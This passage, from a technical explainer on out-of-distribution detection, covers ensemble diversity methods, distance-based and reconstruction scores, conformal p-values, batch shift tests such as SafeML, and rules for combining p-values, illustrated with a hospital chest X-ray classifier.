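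In the most extreme case, with CIFAR-100 as normal data and house numbers as OOD, distance separated the two perfectly and entropy scored 0.36. A likely reason is that five members that each put all their probability on a different class produce an entropy of only log 5, or 1.6 nats. An ambiguous normal image can score higher, because its probability may be spread over many of the 100 classes. Distance doesn't have this problem, because it is small whenever the members make similar predictions, even uncertain ones.

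A different weakness of distance is that members trained past the stopping point also give conflicting answers for normal images, which raises the false-alarm rate. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca et al., 2024) shows how severe this can become on ImageNet.

They start from an earlier method, Agree to Disagree (A2D), which trains members to agree on labelled data and disagree on a separate unlabelled set. For two members, let a and b be the probabilities that they give to the first member's chosen class. The penalty is

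−log[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)].

The penalty is 1.71 when both probabilities are 0.9 and 0.20 when the second falls to 0.1, so training pushes the members towards different answers.

Scalable ensemble diversification needs no unlabelled set because it applies this penalty to the training images, with more weight on difficult ones. An image's weight is its classification loss divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. Early in training, when the average loss might be 2, an image with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1. When the average has fallen to 0.5, an image with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 4. The pressure to disagree therefore grows as the ensemble becomes more accurate and its losses become a more reliable measure of which images are difficult. To save computation, each training step compares only one random pair of members and updates only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

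Their predictive diversity score takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adds these up:

U(x) = Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>m</sub> p<sub>m</sub>(k).

The paper's formula also divides by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking of inputs. If every member assigns probability 1 to one class, the sum is the number of different classes they predict. The five chest classifiers from the first example would score 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.50 out of a possible 2.

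The results below are for ensembles of five on ImageNet. The last two columns give AUROCs for detecting new classes from iNaturalist and from OpenImages, a varied set of objects.

| Training | Score | Accuracy on normal images | iNaturalist | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Averaged probability | 85.5% | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Ordinary ensemble | Predictive diversity | 85.5% | 0.592 | 0.589 |
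| A2D with unlabelled images | Predictive diversity | 85.2% | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Scalable diversification | Predictive diversity | 82.9% | 0.977 | 0.941 |

The members of the ordinary ensemble chose an average of only 1.05 different classes for a normal image, and their diversity was almost useless for detection. Training the members to disagree fixed this. A2D achieved most of the gain and kept nearly all of the accuracy. Scalable diversification added at most another 0.006 to the AUROC and lost another 2.3 percentage points of accuracy.

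With stronger pressure, the ensemble stopped working as a classifier. The version that best detected blurred and other corrupted images had an accuracy of 1.0%, and its five members chose five different classes even for normal images. It separated corrupted from normal images slightly better than the alternatives did, with an AUROC of 0.681 on mild corruption against 0.643 for networks trained with varied settings. A developer could use such an ensemble only for detection and keep an ordinary classifier for the answers, but would then have to run both.

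### Training members on different tasks

Xu and colleagues avoid a direct trade between agreement and disagreement by giving each member a different training objective. All three members of their multi-comprehension ensemble use the same architecture and images:

- the first learns ordinary classification;
- the second, with a method called SimCLR, learns to give two altered copies of one image similar features, without using labels;
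- the third, with supervised contrastive learning, learns to give images of the same class similar features.

The similarity index between networks trained on different tasks was between 0.09 and 0.21, compared with 0.861 for two ordinary classifiers. The system averages its members' features and measures how far the result is from its nearest neighbours among the training images. It doesn't use a disagreement score, so diversity can help only through the averaging.

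With CIFAR-10 as normal data, mixing the tasks lowered mean FPR95 to 5.6%, from 27.8% for three ordinary classifiers. That comparison overstates the effect of diversity, because even a single network with supervised contrastive training reached 11.1%. Three networks that all used this training are a fairer baseline. They reached 10.3%, so mixing the tasks removed nearly half of their misses. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, it reduced FPR95 from 36.7% to 23.4%.

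On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 35.7% to 30.7% on average, and the three contrastive networks did better on one of the four OOD sets. A pairing experiment on the CIFAR-10 benchmark supports diversity more directly. Two supervised contrastive networks together had an FPR95 of 12.3%, but replacing one with a SimCLR network, which is much weaker alone, reduced it to 9.4%.

To avoid running three networks, Xu and colleagues also trained a single network to reproduce the ensemble's output. The single network kept most of the benefit, with an FPR95 of 8.2%.

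### Building an ensemble from one trained network

*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) creates redundant classifiers without training more networks. The method randomly changes the weights of one hidden layer in a trained classifier. This would normally damage the classifier, so the method then adjusts the next layer to undo the damage on a set of normal images.

Let h(x) be the original output of the hidden layer, and h̃(x) its output after the change. If the next layer originally had weights W₀ and offsets b₀, its new values W and b minimise

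Σ<sub>x</sub> ‖W h̃(x) + b − (W₀ h(x) + b₀)‖² + λ(‖W − W₀‖² + ‖b − b₀‖²).

The first part keeps the layer's output on normal images close to the original, and the second prevents large corrections. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no further gradient training. Each new random change produces another member.

The correction removes the effect of the random change on a new input if that effect can be predicted from the change's effects on the normal images. Otherwise part of the effect remains, and that part differs between members. The members should therefore agree on normal data but can disagree on other inputs.

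On CIFAR-10, with 1,024 training images for the correction, the method reached an FPR95 of 33.1% on near-OOD data, against 40.4% for five separately trained networks. On far-OOD data the figures were 18.2% and 19.5%. The separately trained networks still classified more accurately, at 96.6% against 95.6%. Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and constructing the new members took at most about 100 seconds more. Training 50 separate networks would have taken about 400,500 seconds. Constructed and separately trained members take about the same compute to run.

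The correction also helped on ImageNet, where it raised the AUROC on near-OOD data from 0.725 with random changes alone to 0.765 and reduced accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A Mahalanobis distance score from the original network did better, at 0.788. On simulated robots, the method detected unfamiliar movements of an ant-like robot almost perfectly (0.998) but scored 0.343 on a humanoid.

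Quint acknowledges that an unfamiliar input need not increase disagreement. One reason is that all members share the layers before the first change, so they also share any failure of those layers to separate fractures from pneumothorax. Separately trained networks could learn different features.

### What it costs to need unfamiliar data

A2D, maximum classifier discrepancy and the method with arbitrary labels all need unlabelled data that include unfamiliar inputs. This requirement may be easy to meet for A2D, because Rubinstein and colleagues found that the choice of unlabelled dataset made little difference. The method with arbitrary labels depends more on its unlabelled batch. In Țifrea and colleagues' main tests, half of each batch was OOD, and the test images came from the same mixture. The method also worked with smaller proportions, but they advise against using it for very rare anomalies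 or for decisions in real time. For example, a hospital could use it to find an outbreak at the end of the week, but couldn't rely on it to prevent the first wrong diagnosis.

Some of the other methods also rely on OOD data, though less obviously. Vyas and colleagues trained only on known classes, but used an OOD dataset to choose settings and to decide which version of each network to keep. Rubinstein and colleagues report the diversified ensembles that did best on the OOD sets in question, so a developer who can't select ensembles this way should expect somewhat lower scores. Quint chose all settings using only normal data, so those results are a better guide to what a hospital could reproduce.

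For a developer with only normal data, training networks on different tasks has the best support if the budget covers several networks. Perturbing one network takes less compute. Neither method guarantees that members will miss different fractures. The papers mostly measure diversity through features or predictions rather than by counting the inputs that every member misses. A hospital can estimate that count by leaving a known condition out of training and running each member as a separate detector on images of that condition. If two members each miss 10% of the images and both miss the same 9%, adding the second member reduces the share missed only from 10% to 9%.

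## How are outputs compared with a stored reference?

A combined detector uses some of its stored normal examples to define the anomaly score, for example by averaging the internal features of each class, and others to show which scores are usual. The same examples can't serve both purposes. If the score is the distance to the nearest stored image, every stored image scores zero because it is its own nearest match, and a new normal image would look anomalous by comparison. A developer therefore splits the normal data, fits the score on one part and calculates the comparison scores on the rest.

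### What to store

Suppose a hospital has 100,000 normal X-rays of about one million pixels each. Its two-class network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, the features just before the output layer. The hospital has four options, whose approximate sizes assume one byte per pixel and four bytes per number.

| Stored data | Size | Possible comparisons | Patient information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 105 GB | Any score, including those for a future network | Complete images |
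| Features | 0.8 GB | Distance to individual examples | One description per image |
| Two class means and a covariance matrix | 17 MB | Distance to class averages | Averages over many patients |
| Past anomaly scores | 0.4 MB | Rank of one particular score | One number per image |

The options lower in the table take less space and hold less patient information, but they allow fewer kinds of comparison. Features from one network can't be used with another, so a hospital that keeps only features loses its reference when it retrains the classifier. Class averages don't show whether a class forms one group or several. A list of scores is enough to rank a new score, but not to calculate a different type of score. Features also shouldn't count as anonymous just because a person can't read them, since each set still describes one patient's image.

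A smaller reference does not necessarily make detection worse. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how much an input would increase the diversity of each class's features, and weight the results by the classifier's probabilities. The method stores little more than the main direction of each class's features. On ImageNet, it reached an average AUROC of 0.890 when fitted on 1% of the training images and 0.886 when fitted on all of them, a difference within the reported variation. One reason they give is that the classifier's probabilities don't depend on the size of the reference.

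### Distance to class averages

The Mahalanobis score, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced for trained classifiers, needs only class averages and a measure of spread. Let h(x) be the features of input x, μ<sub>c</sub> the mean features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together around their class means. The score is

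U(x) = min<sub>c</sub> (h(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ<sub>c</sub>).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal images vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 2 units from the mean along the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1, while an image 2 units away along the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16.

The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* supports this assumption by noting that assigning images to the nearest class by this distance is about as accurate as using softmax. This is only indirect support, because the nearest class can be the right one even if the distance doesn't describe how far normal images stray from it.

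When the assumption fails, the score can miss an obvious gap in the data. Suppose pneumothorax images form two groups, one from standing patients and one from patients lying down. Their mean falls in the empty space between the groups. A fracture image that falls near that mean gets a score near zero, so it looks more normal than any real pneumothorax image.

Too few examples cause a different failure. With 1,000 fitting images and 2,048 features, Σ has no inverse, because the images don't vary in more than half of the directions. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this is common and that the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse. But a pseudo-inverse gives those directions a weight of zero, so if a fracture differed from normal images only in those directions, the difference would add nothing to its score.

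Later versions change the features or the comparison. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), this removes the score's dependence on that length. *MahaVar* (2026) adds that normalised features fit the Gaussian assumption better. The relative Mahalanobis distance instead subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, so that the score reflects only deviations from a particular class.

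### Distance to the nearest examples

A nearest-neighbour score compares the input with individual examples. Let z(x) be the features of x divided by their length, and let z<sub>(k)</sub> be the k-th closest stored feature vector. The score is

U(x) = ‖z(x) − z<sub>(k)</sub>‖.

A large distance means that few normal examples lie nearby. This score requires no assumption about the shape of a class, so it would detect the fracture between the two groups of pneumothorax images. But the stored examples must cover every normal condition densely enough. If k is 10 and the reference contains only five images of patients with pacemakers, the tenth neighbour of any new pacemaker image belongs to another group, so the image may cause a false alarm.

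It also relies on unfamiliar inputs having unfamiliar features, which often isn't true for closely related classes. Pasarkar and Dieng tested several scores with ImageNet as the normal data. The table shows FPR95 percentages averaged over three networks. SSB-Hard is a near-OOD set. The last column also includes two sets not shown separately.

| Score | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist | Textures | Mean of five sets |
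|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.6 | 41.1 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.5 | 41.1 | 27.5 | 53.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 83.2 | 18.6 | 41.6 | 45.1 |
| Vendi novelty score | 76.1 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 39.0 |

Of the four scores, the nearest-neighbour score did best on textures and worst on SSB-Hard, where even plain softmax did better. The Vendi score comes from the paper that ran the comparison, but the contrast between the older scores doesn't depend on it.

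Nearest-neighbour search is slow because it compares each input with many stored vectors. The Mahalanobis score was also slow when Pasarkar and Dieng tested its relative version on a ResNet-50 network. They measured 64.7 milliseconds per image, including the classifier itself, and 0.8 milliseconds for their own score. Much of that time looks avoidable because all classes share one covariance matrix. A developer can rescale the features once and then calculate ordinary distances to the class means, instead of repeating the matrix multiplication for each of 1,000 classes.

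### Isolation and reconstruction

An isolation forest consists of many trees of random cuts. To build one tree, the algorithm draws a small sample of the reference, picks a feature at random, cuts the sample at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on each part until every example is alone. Unusual inputs need fewer cuts. If L(x) is the average number of cuts over many trees and c(m) is the number expected for a sample of m examples, the score is

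U(x) = 2<sup>−L(x)/c(m)</sup>.

With 256 examples per tree, c(m) is about 10.2. An input that takes 4 cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. The method assumes that anomalies have unusual feature values and that normal examples lie close together.

Diers and Pigorsch applied the forest to a classifier's predicted probabilities and found that the second assumption can clearly fail. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, the forest had an average FPR95 of 30%, against 37% for the maximum softmax probability, but with CIFAR-100 it had 94%, against 50%. A likely reason is that they used the standard software settings, which give each tree at most 256 examples, or two or three per CIFAR-100 class. A confident prediction for one class then has few neighbours, so a normal image is about as easy to isolate as an unfamiliar one. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because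 the forest did better than softmax on a set of 196 car models (75% against 96%).

An autoencoder takes a different approach. It is a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. A developer trains it on normal examples only and uses the rebuilding error as the score. If an image has d pixels x<sub>j</sub> and the network returns x̂<sub>j</sub>, then

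U(x) = (1/d) Σ<sub>j</sub> (x<sub>j</sub> − x̂<sub>j</sub>)².

The stored reference here is the network's weights. The score depends on a network trained on normal images rebuilding unfamiliar ones badly, but a blank image is easy to rebuild whatever the training data. Averaging the error over all pixels can also hide small abnormalities. Suppose normal X-rays have an average error of 0.010, and a fracture adds an error of 0.5 on 1,000 of an image's one million pixels. The score rises by only 0.0005, to 0.0105, and that rise is probably smaller than the ordinary difference between two normal images.

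### Turning a score into a p-value

A conformal p-value is a formal version of an input's rank among reference scores that played no part in fitting. With n reference inputs X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub>, the formula in Bashari, Sesia and Romano's *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) is

p(x) = (1 + number of i with U(X<sub>i</sub>) ≥ U(x)) / (n + 1).

In the hospital example from the first section, 30 of 1,000 reference images scored at least as high as the fracture image, so its p-value is 31/1,001, or 3.1%. The p-value measures how often a normal image would score that high. It is not the probability that the image is normal, which also depends on how common fractures are.

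If the hospital flags every input with p ≤ α, its false-alarm rate is at most α. The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the reference inputs and the new normal input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Let R be the new score's rank from the top among all n + 1 scores. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. Its p-value is R/(n + 1), so

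P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Ties can only increase p, which makes false alarms rarer.

With n = 99 reference scores, a normal input's score is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks. A 5% threshold flags an input when at most four reference scores are at least as large as its own, because (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. A normal input falls in those top five ranks, and is therefore flagged, exactly 5% of the time.

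With n reference examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when no reference score is as large as the new one. With 50 examples, that is 1/51, or 1.96%, so a hospital that set a 1% threshold would never flag anything. It needs at least 99 examples for a 1% threshold and 999 for a 0.1% threshold. Bashari and colleagues note that very small p-values matter most when a large volume of normal data contains only a few anomalies, because even a 1% false-alarm rate would then produce many more false alarms than real detections.

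The guarantee applies to any score, including a useless one. If the hospital assigned scores at random, it would still flag only 5% of normal images, but it would also flag only 5% of fractures. A conformal p-value therefore controls false alarms, but the detection rate depends on the score. The guarantee no longer holds if the reference set contains anomalies or has stopped resembling current normal inputs.

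### The guarantee for one particular reference set

The false-alarm guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets a hospital might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may give little reassurance to a user who has only one. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring images, the threshold will be too low, and the user will get too many false alarms for as long as the set is in use.

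Suppose many hospitals each collect 99 normal images and flag inputs with p ≤ 0.05. If the scores have no ties, it follows from the ranks that the hospitals' true false-alarm rates have a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. The average rate is 5%, as guaranteed, but about 44% of the hospitals have a higher rate. One in twenty has a rate above 9%, and one in twenty has a rate below 2%. With 999 images each, nine in ten hospitals have a rate between about 3.9% and 6.2%.

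Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of reference set, the false-alarm rate is at most t at every threshold t. If δ is 0.1, a hospital that collects its own reference set has at least a 90% chance of getting valid p-values from it.

A simpler calculation for a single threshold shows the drawback of this approach. A hospital with 99 reference images can flag an input only when at most one reference score is at least as large as the input's, which means p ≤ 0.02. About 96% of hospitals that follow this rule have a true false-alarm rate of 5% or less. But the average rate across all hospitals using the rule is only 2%, so they miss fractures that the ordinary 5% rule would catch. Bates and colleagues also found that their stronger guarantees sometimes reduced detection. Collecting more normal images reduces uncertainty about the false-alarm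 rate without requiring such a strict rule.

Using one reference set for many inputs also makes their p-values depend on each other. The correlation between any two is only 1/(n + 2), but its effect adds up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, which combines p-values assuming they are independent, can have a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when the batch is three times as large as the reference set.

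### Testing a whole batch

A two-sample test avoids this problem because it allows for random variation in both the batch and the reference. Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, argue that detectors for single inputs are poorly suited to finding shifts in a distribution. They calculate an anomaly score for every input in a window of recent data, then compare these scores with those of a reference window. Their measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

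D = max<sub>t</sub> |F<sub>batch</sub>(t) − F<sub>ref</sub>(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of scores that are at most t. D is 0 when the two sets of scores have identical distributions and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Comparing the new scores with the reference scores as a group can reveal a shift in which no single input looks strange. Suppose that 1,000 reference scores lie evenly between 0 and 0.40, so a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 0.38. The hospital then installs a new scanner, and the scores of its images lie evenly between 0.10 and 0.38. The detector flags none of them, although it would normally flag one image in twenty. But 25% of the reference scores are below 0.10 and none of the new ones are, so D is 0.25.

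Whether 0.25 is convincing depends on the size of the batch. For n reference scores and m new ones, D exceeds approximately

1.36 √((n + m)/(nm))

in only 5% of batches when nothing has changed. The limit is 0.31 for 20 images and 0.20 for 50. Twenty images from the new scanner would probably not be enough, but 50 probably would. At ten X-rays an hour, the hospital would have acted on five hours of results before the alarm.

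A batch test, by contrast, can miss rare anomalies. One fracture among 50 images can change D by at most 0.02, however strange it looks, so a hospital still needs the single-input test. A batch alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier has become less accurate. Dadalto and colleagues distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, such as slight image corruption that leaves the correct predictions unchanged, and either kind can produce a large D.

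### SafeML

SafeML, a monitoring method from Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, makes a similar comparison for each class and each input feature. It works with any classifier because it doesn't use the classifier's internal calculations:

1. Train a classifier on trusted, labelled data and measure its accuracy.
2. Store the distribution of every feature for each class.
3. In operation, collect incoming inputs in a buffer and group them by predicted class, since their true classes are unknown.
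4. For each class, measure the distance between the buffered and stored distributions.
5. If the distance is small, trust the classifier. If it is slightly too large, collect more data. If it is much too large, switch to another system or call a human operator.

Grouping by predicted class helps detect a class that was missing from training. If a hospital's classifier was never trained on fractures and labels them as pneumothorax, the pneumothorax group gradually accumulates images whose features don't match the stored pneumothorax distribution.

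The distance can be the KS statistic or one of several alternatives. The Kuiper distance is the sum of the largest gaps in each direction between the two cumulative curves. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, and the Anderson–Darling distance gives more weight to their tails. All of these compare one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. For example, suppose half of normal network connections send many small packets and the other half send a few large ones. An attack that alternates between many large packets and a few small ones could leave the distributions of packet count and packet size unchanged.

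Aslansefat and colleagues also use the distance to estimate the classifier's accuracy without labels. Their tests on artificial data show that these estimates can be badly wrong. In one dataset, opposite corners of a square belong to the same class, so a straight line can't separate the classes. A linear classifier's accuracy was 51% in the worst of ten test rounds, but the KS-based estimate was 77% and the Anderson–Darling estimate was 90%. For a random forest, the worst accuracy was 99.6% and the KS-based estimate was 93%. The method therefore overestimated accuracy most for the classifier that was barely better than guessing, which is a dangerous error in a safety check.

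The security tests used CICIDS2017, a collection of simulated network traffic with labelled attacks. Wednesday's traffic included several denial-of-service attacks, and Thursday's included password guessing and attacks on web pages. In each of 100 rounds, Aslansefat and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on a random 70% of a day's data and used the rest to compare the distances with accuracy. The Kuiper and Wasserstein distances did best on Wednesday's data. On Thursday's data, KS was also among the best, although the results varied considerably between rounds. Aslansefat and colleagues conclude that KS is the most effective measure overall, which is hard to reconcile with the Wednesday results.

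The split was random, so the training data and the remaining data came from the same mixture of traffic and attacks. The experiment therefore tested whether distance correlates with accuracy, not whether SafeML detects a new kind of attack.

In a second test, closer to live monitoring, Aslansefat and colleagues took the first 1,500 records of one class as a reference and moved a window of 1,500 records through Wednesday's traffic. The average distance between the two generally changed when the type of traffic changed. It changed only slightly for one attack class and did not reveal another that had very few records. The team suggests a smaller window for the rare class.

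A smaller window helps only up to a point, because it makes a short attack easier to see but also makes the measurement noisier. An attack of 15 records can change D by at most 0.01 in a window of 1,500 records, where random variation alone often produces 0.05. In a window of 100 that contains all 15, the attack can change D by up to 0.15, but the limit for random variation rises to 0.14.

### Choosing the buffer size and threshold

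SafeML's documentation gives no universally safe buffer size or threshold and leaves both to experts on each application. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing them in *Keep your Distance*. They set the buffer size with power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. They get the size of that difference by comparing the training and test data. For the threshold, they start with the distance between the training data and the test inputs that the classifier got wrong. They then raise it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and count correct and false alarms at each step.

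One test of the procedure used CARLA, a driving simulator, and a classifier that recognised safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles. The power analysis gave a minimum of 91 samples. Multiplying this by 1.3 as a margin gives about 118, and the test used 120, which is four seconds of data at 30 frames per second. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, misclassified inputs were farther from the training data, with an average KS distance of 0.083 compared with 0.019 for correctly classified inputs.

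Setting a threshold for live batches was harder. For the moderate driver, Farhad and colleagues found a suitable threshold for every measure except KS, which the original SafeML paper had recommended. For the dangerous driver, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse, and tests in two other simulated towns gave similar results. The monitor was therefore least reliable where a warning would matter most. The test was also easier than real use because it left out every batch between its two categories: "correct" batches, where the classifier got at least 80% right, and "incorrect" ones, where it got everything wrong.

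A test on German traffic signs gave better results. The classifier was 99.7% accurate and made too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues treated one type of sign as outside its scope, which lowered its accuracy to 97.5%. They measured distances between the network's last-layer features instead of raw pixels. With enough images, a threshold on the distance completely separated the group of correctly classified images from the group of misclassified ones, most of which showed the excluded sign. However, they had used the true labels to sort the images into these groups. A buffer in a moving car would contain a mixture, and a few unfamiliar signs among many familiar ones would change the distance much less.

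For video, 120 samples may also be too few. Standard power analysis assumes independent samples, but frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so four seconds of driving contain far fewer than 120 independent samples. Grouping by predicted class adds to the delay. If the classifier gives a particular label to one input in ten, collecting 120 inputs with that label takes about 1,200 frames, or 40 seconds. Even if the buffer fills in four seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres before the first comparison. A batch test can still warn a driver that fog has made the camera unreliable, but responding in time to a kangaroo on the road requires a score computed from a single input.

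## How are several scores combined into one decision?

A combined detector relies mainly on whether the classifiers agree and how far the input lies from the reference. Treating each as a yes or no gives four cases.

| Classifiers | Input near the reference | Input far from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Probably a normal input with a reliable answer | Possibly a shared error on something new, or a known class under new conditions |
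| Disagree | Probably a difficult input of a familiar kind | Probably an unfamiliar input with an unreliable answer |

Combining scores needs the most care when the classifiers agree on an input that is far from the reference. Five chest classifiers might all label an image of a knee "pneumothorax" with 95% probability, because they were trained on the same images and tend to make the same mistakes. A detector that relied only on disagreement would accept the image. But the classifiers can also agree and be right, as when an image of a real pneumothorax is far from the reference because it came from a new scanner. Agreement and distance can't distinguish these two cases, so the hospital should send such images to a radiologist.

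Agreement among the classifiers therefore shouldn't cancel out a large distance from the reference. Suppose the knee's disagreement score has a p-value of 0.60 and its distance score has one of 0.001. Their average is 0.30, so a detector that flags inputs with an average below 0.05 would accept the knee. Fisher's method, explained below, combines the same two p-values into 0.005, so a detector with the same threshold would flag it.

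### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores have different units, so their sum usually depends almost entirely on the largest one. With two classes, the maximum-softmax score lies between 0 and 0.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal image with 2,048 features is around 2,000 and typically varies by about 64 between normal images, so adding the softmax score to it would make almost no difference.

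Three common methods use the reference set to rescale each score:

- The z-score subtracts the mean of the reference scores and divides by their standard deviation.
- Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest reference score and divides by the range.
- Quantile normalisation replaces the score with its rank among the reference scores, which is the p-value from the previous section.

The z-score corrects for a distribution's centre and spread but not its shape. If the reference scores follow a bell curve, 0.13% of normal inputs have a z-score above 3. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, 1.8% do, about 14 times as many. Min–max scaling depends on the two most extreme reference examples. If one odd image scores 100 and all the others score below 10, the others fall in the bottom tenth of the scale.

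Quantile normalisation avoids both problems, but it discards how far a score lies beyond the reference scores. With 1,000 reference images, a score slightly above the highest reference score and one a hundred times higher both get a p-value of 1/1,001.

Dadalto and colleagues compared the three methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They computed 14 anomaly scores from this one network, rescaled them and combined them in simple ways. The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight OOD sets.

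| Rescaling | Average of the scores | Most anomalous score | Least anomalous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 0.891 | 0.879 | 0.856 |
| z-score | 0.893 | 0.874 | 0.867 |
| Quantile | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.865 |

The choice of rescaling method changed the results by at most 0.011, and quantile normalisation did no better than z-scores when the scores were averaged. The practical advantage of quantile normalisation is that it produces p-values, which allow better combination rules. One of these, Fisher's method, reached 0.898 on the same scores.

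### Evidence that cancels

Adding scores can hide OOD inputs even when the scores share a common scale. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two independent scores. On normal inputs, both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a certain kind of OOD input, the mean of one score rises to +1 and the mean of the other falls to −1. The sum has the same distribution as on normal inputs, so a test of the sum that flags 5% of normal inputs also flags only 5% of these OOD inputs.

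Testing each score separately at 2.5% keeps the total false-alarm rate just below 5% and detects about 17% of these inputs. If the shifts are +3 and −3, separate tests detect 85%, while the sum still detects 5%. If both means rise to +1, the sum detects 41% and separate tests only about 31%. Adding scores works well when many of them rise a little, and separate tests work well when one rises a lot. A developer who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive can't tell which case to expect.

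Agreement among classifiers can cause this kind of cancellation. When they confidently agree on a knee, the disagreement score is lower than usual, and adding it to the distance score makes the knee look more normal. Magesh and colleagues point out that a large p-value is not evidence that the input is normal, although a small one is evidence against it.

### Voting and corrected thresholds

The simplest way to use separate tests is to flag an input if any of them flags it. With three independent tests, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a normal input is

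1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

Requiring two of the three tests to flag an input lowers the false alarm rate to 0.7%. Each test's threshold could then be loosened to a false alarm rate of about 13.5%, and the combined rate would still be 5%. However, a majority vote works poorly when only one score responds to an anomaly, as with the knee.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the "any test" rule but makes each test stricter. With K scores and a desired false-alarm rate α, it flags an input if any p-value is at most α/K. However the scores depend on each other, the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, which is K × α/K = α. With three scores and α = 5%, the correction flags an input if any p-value is at most about 1.67%.

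Bonferroni ignores everything except the smallest p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also uses the others. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the input if, for any k,

p<sub>(k)</sub> ≤ kα/K.

With three scores and an overall level of 5%, the limits are 1.67% for the smallest p-value, 3.33% for the next and 5% for the largest. An input with p-values of 3%, 3% and 4% passes the Bonferroni test but fails this one, because all three are below 5%.

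Statisticians designed the procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejected hypotheses that were true. In OOD detection, each hypothesis is that one score looks normal. When the input is normal, every rejection is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate equals the false-alarm rate.

### Adding up weak evidence

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values, so several moderately unusual scores can add up to a flag. Suppose an X-ray has p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30. Their product is 0.0012. That is not itself a p-value, because the product of three numbers below one is often small even for normal inputs. If the scores are independent, the statistic

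X = −2 Σ<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>

follows a known distribution on normal inputs, the chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. For a product t, this gives a combined p-value of

t × Σ<sub>i=0</sub><sup>K−1</sup> (−ln t)<sup>i</sup> / i!.

The product of the three p-values is t = 0.0012, so −ln t is 6.725 and the combined p-value is 0.0012 × (1 + 6.725 + 22.616) = 0.036. For in-distribution inputs, the product of three independent p-values is this small 3.6% of the time, so a 5% test flags the X-ray.

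Stouffer's method converts each p-value into the point on a bell curve with that much area to its right. For the three p-values, these points are 1.75, 1.28 and 0.52. The method then adds them and divides the sum by √K, which gives 2.05 and a combined p-value of 0.020.

The table gives the combined p-values for this X-ray and two other inputs.

| Individual p-values | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg | Fisher | Stouffer |
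|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| 0.01, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods flag the first input at the 5% level, while Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg flag the second. Fisher's method responds more than Stouffer's to one very small p-value. In Stouffer's method, a p-value above 0.5 becomes a negative number and offsets the evidence from other scores. In Fisher's method, a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to the statistic, but each extra score still raises the threshold for flagging an input.

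The choice of rule can determine whether a case is flagged. In the first section's invented example, the fracture had a p-value of about 3.1% for the averaged prediction and 30% for feature distance. Stouffer's method gives a combined p-value of 4.6%, Fisher's method gives 5.3% and Bonferroni's gives 6.2%. With a 5% threshold, only Stouffer's method flags the fracture. The hospital should therefore choose its rule before looking at the cases it wants to catch.

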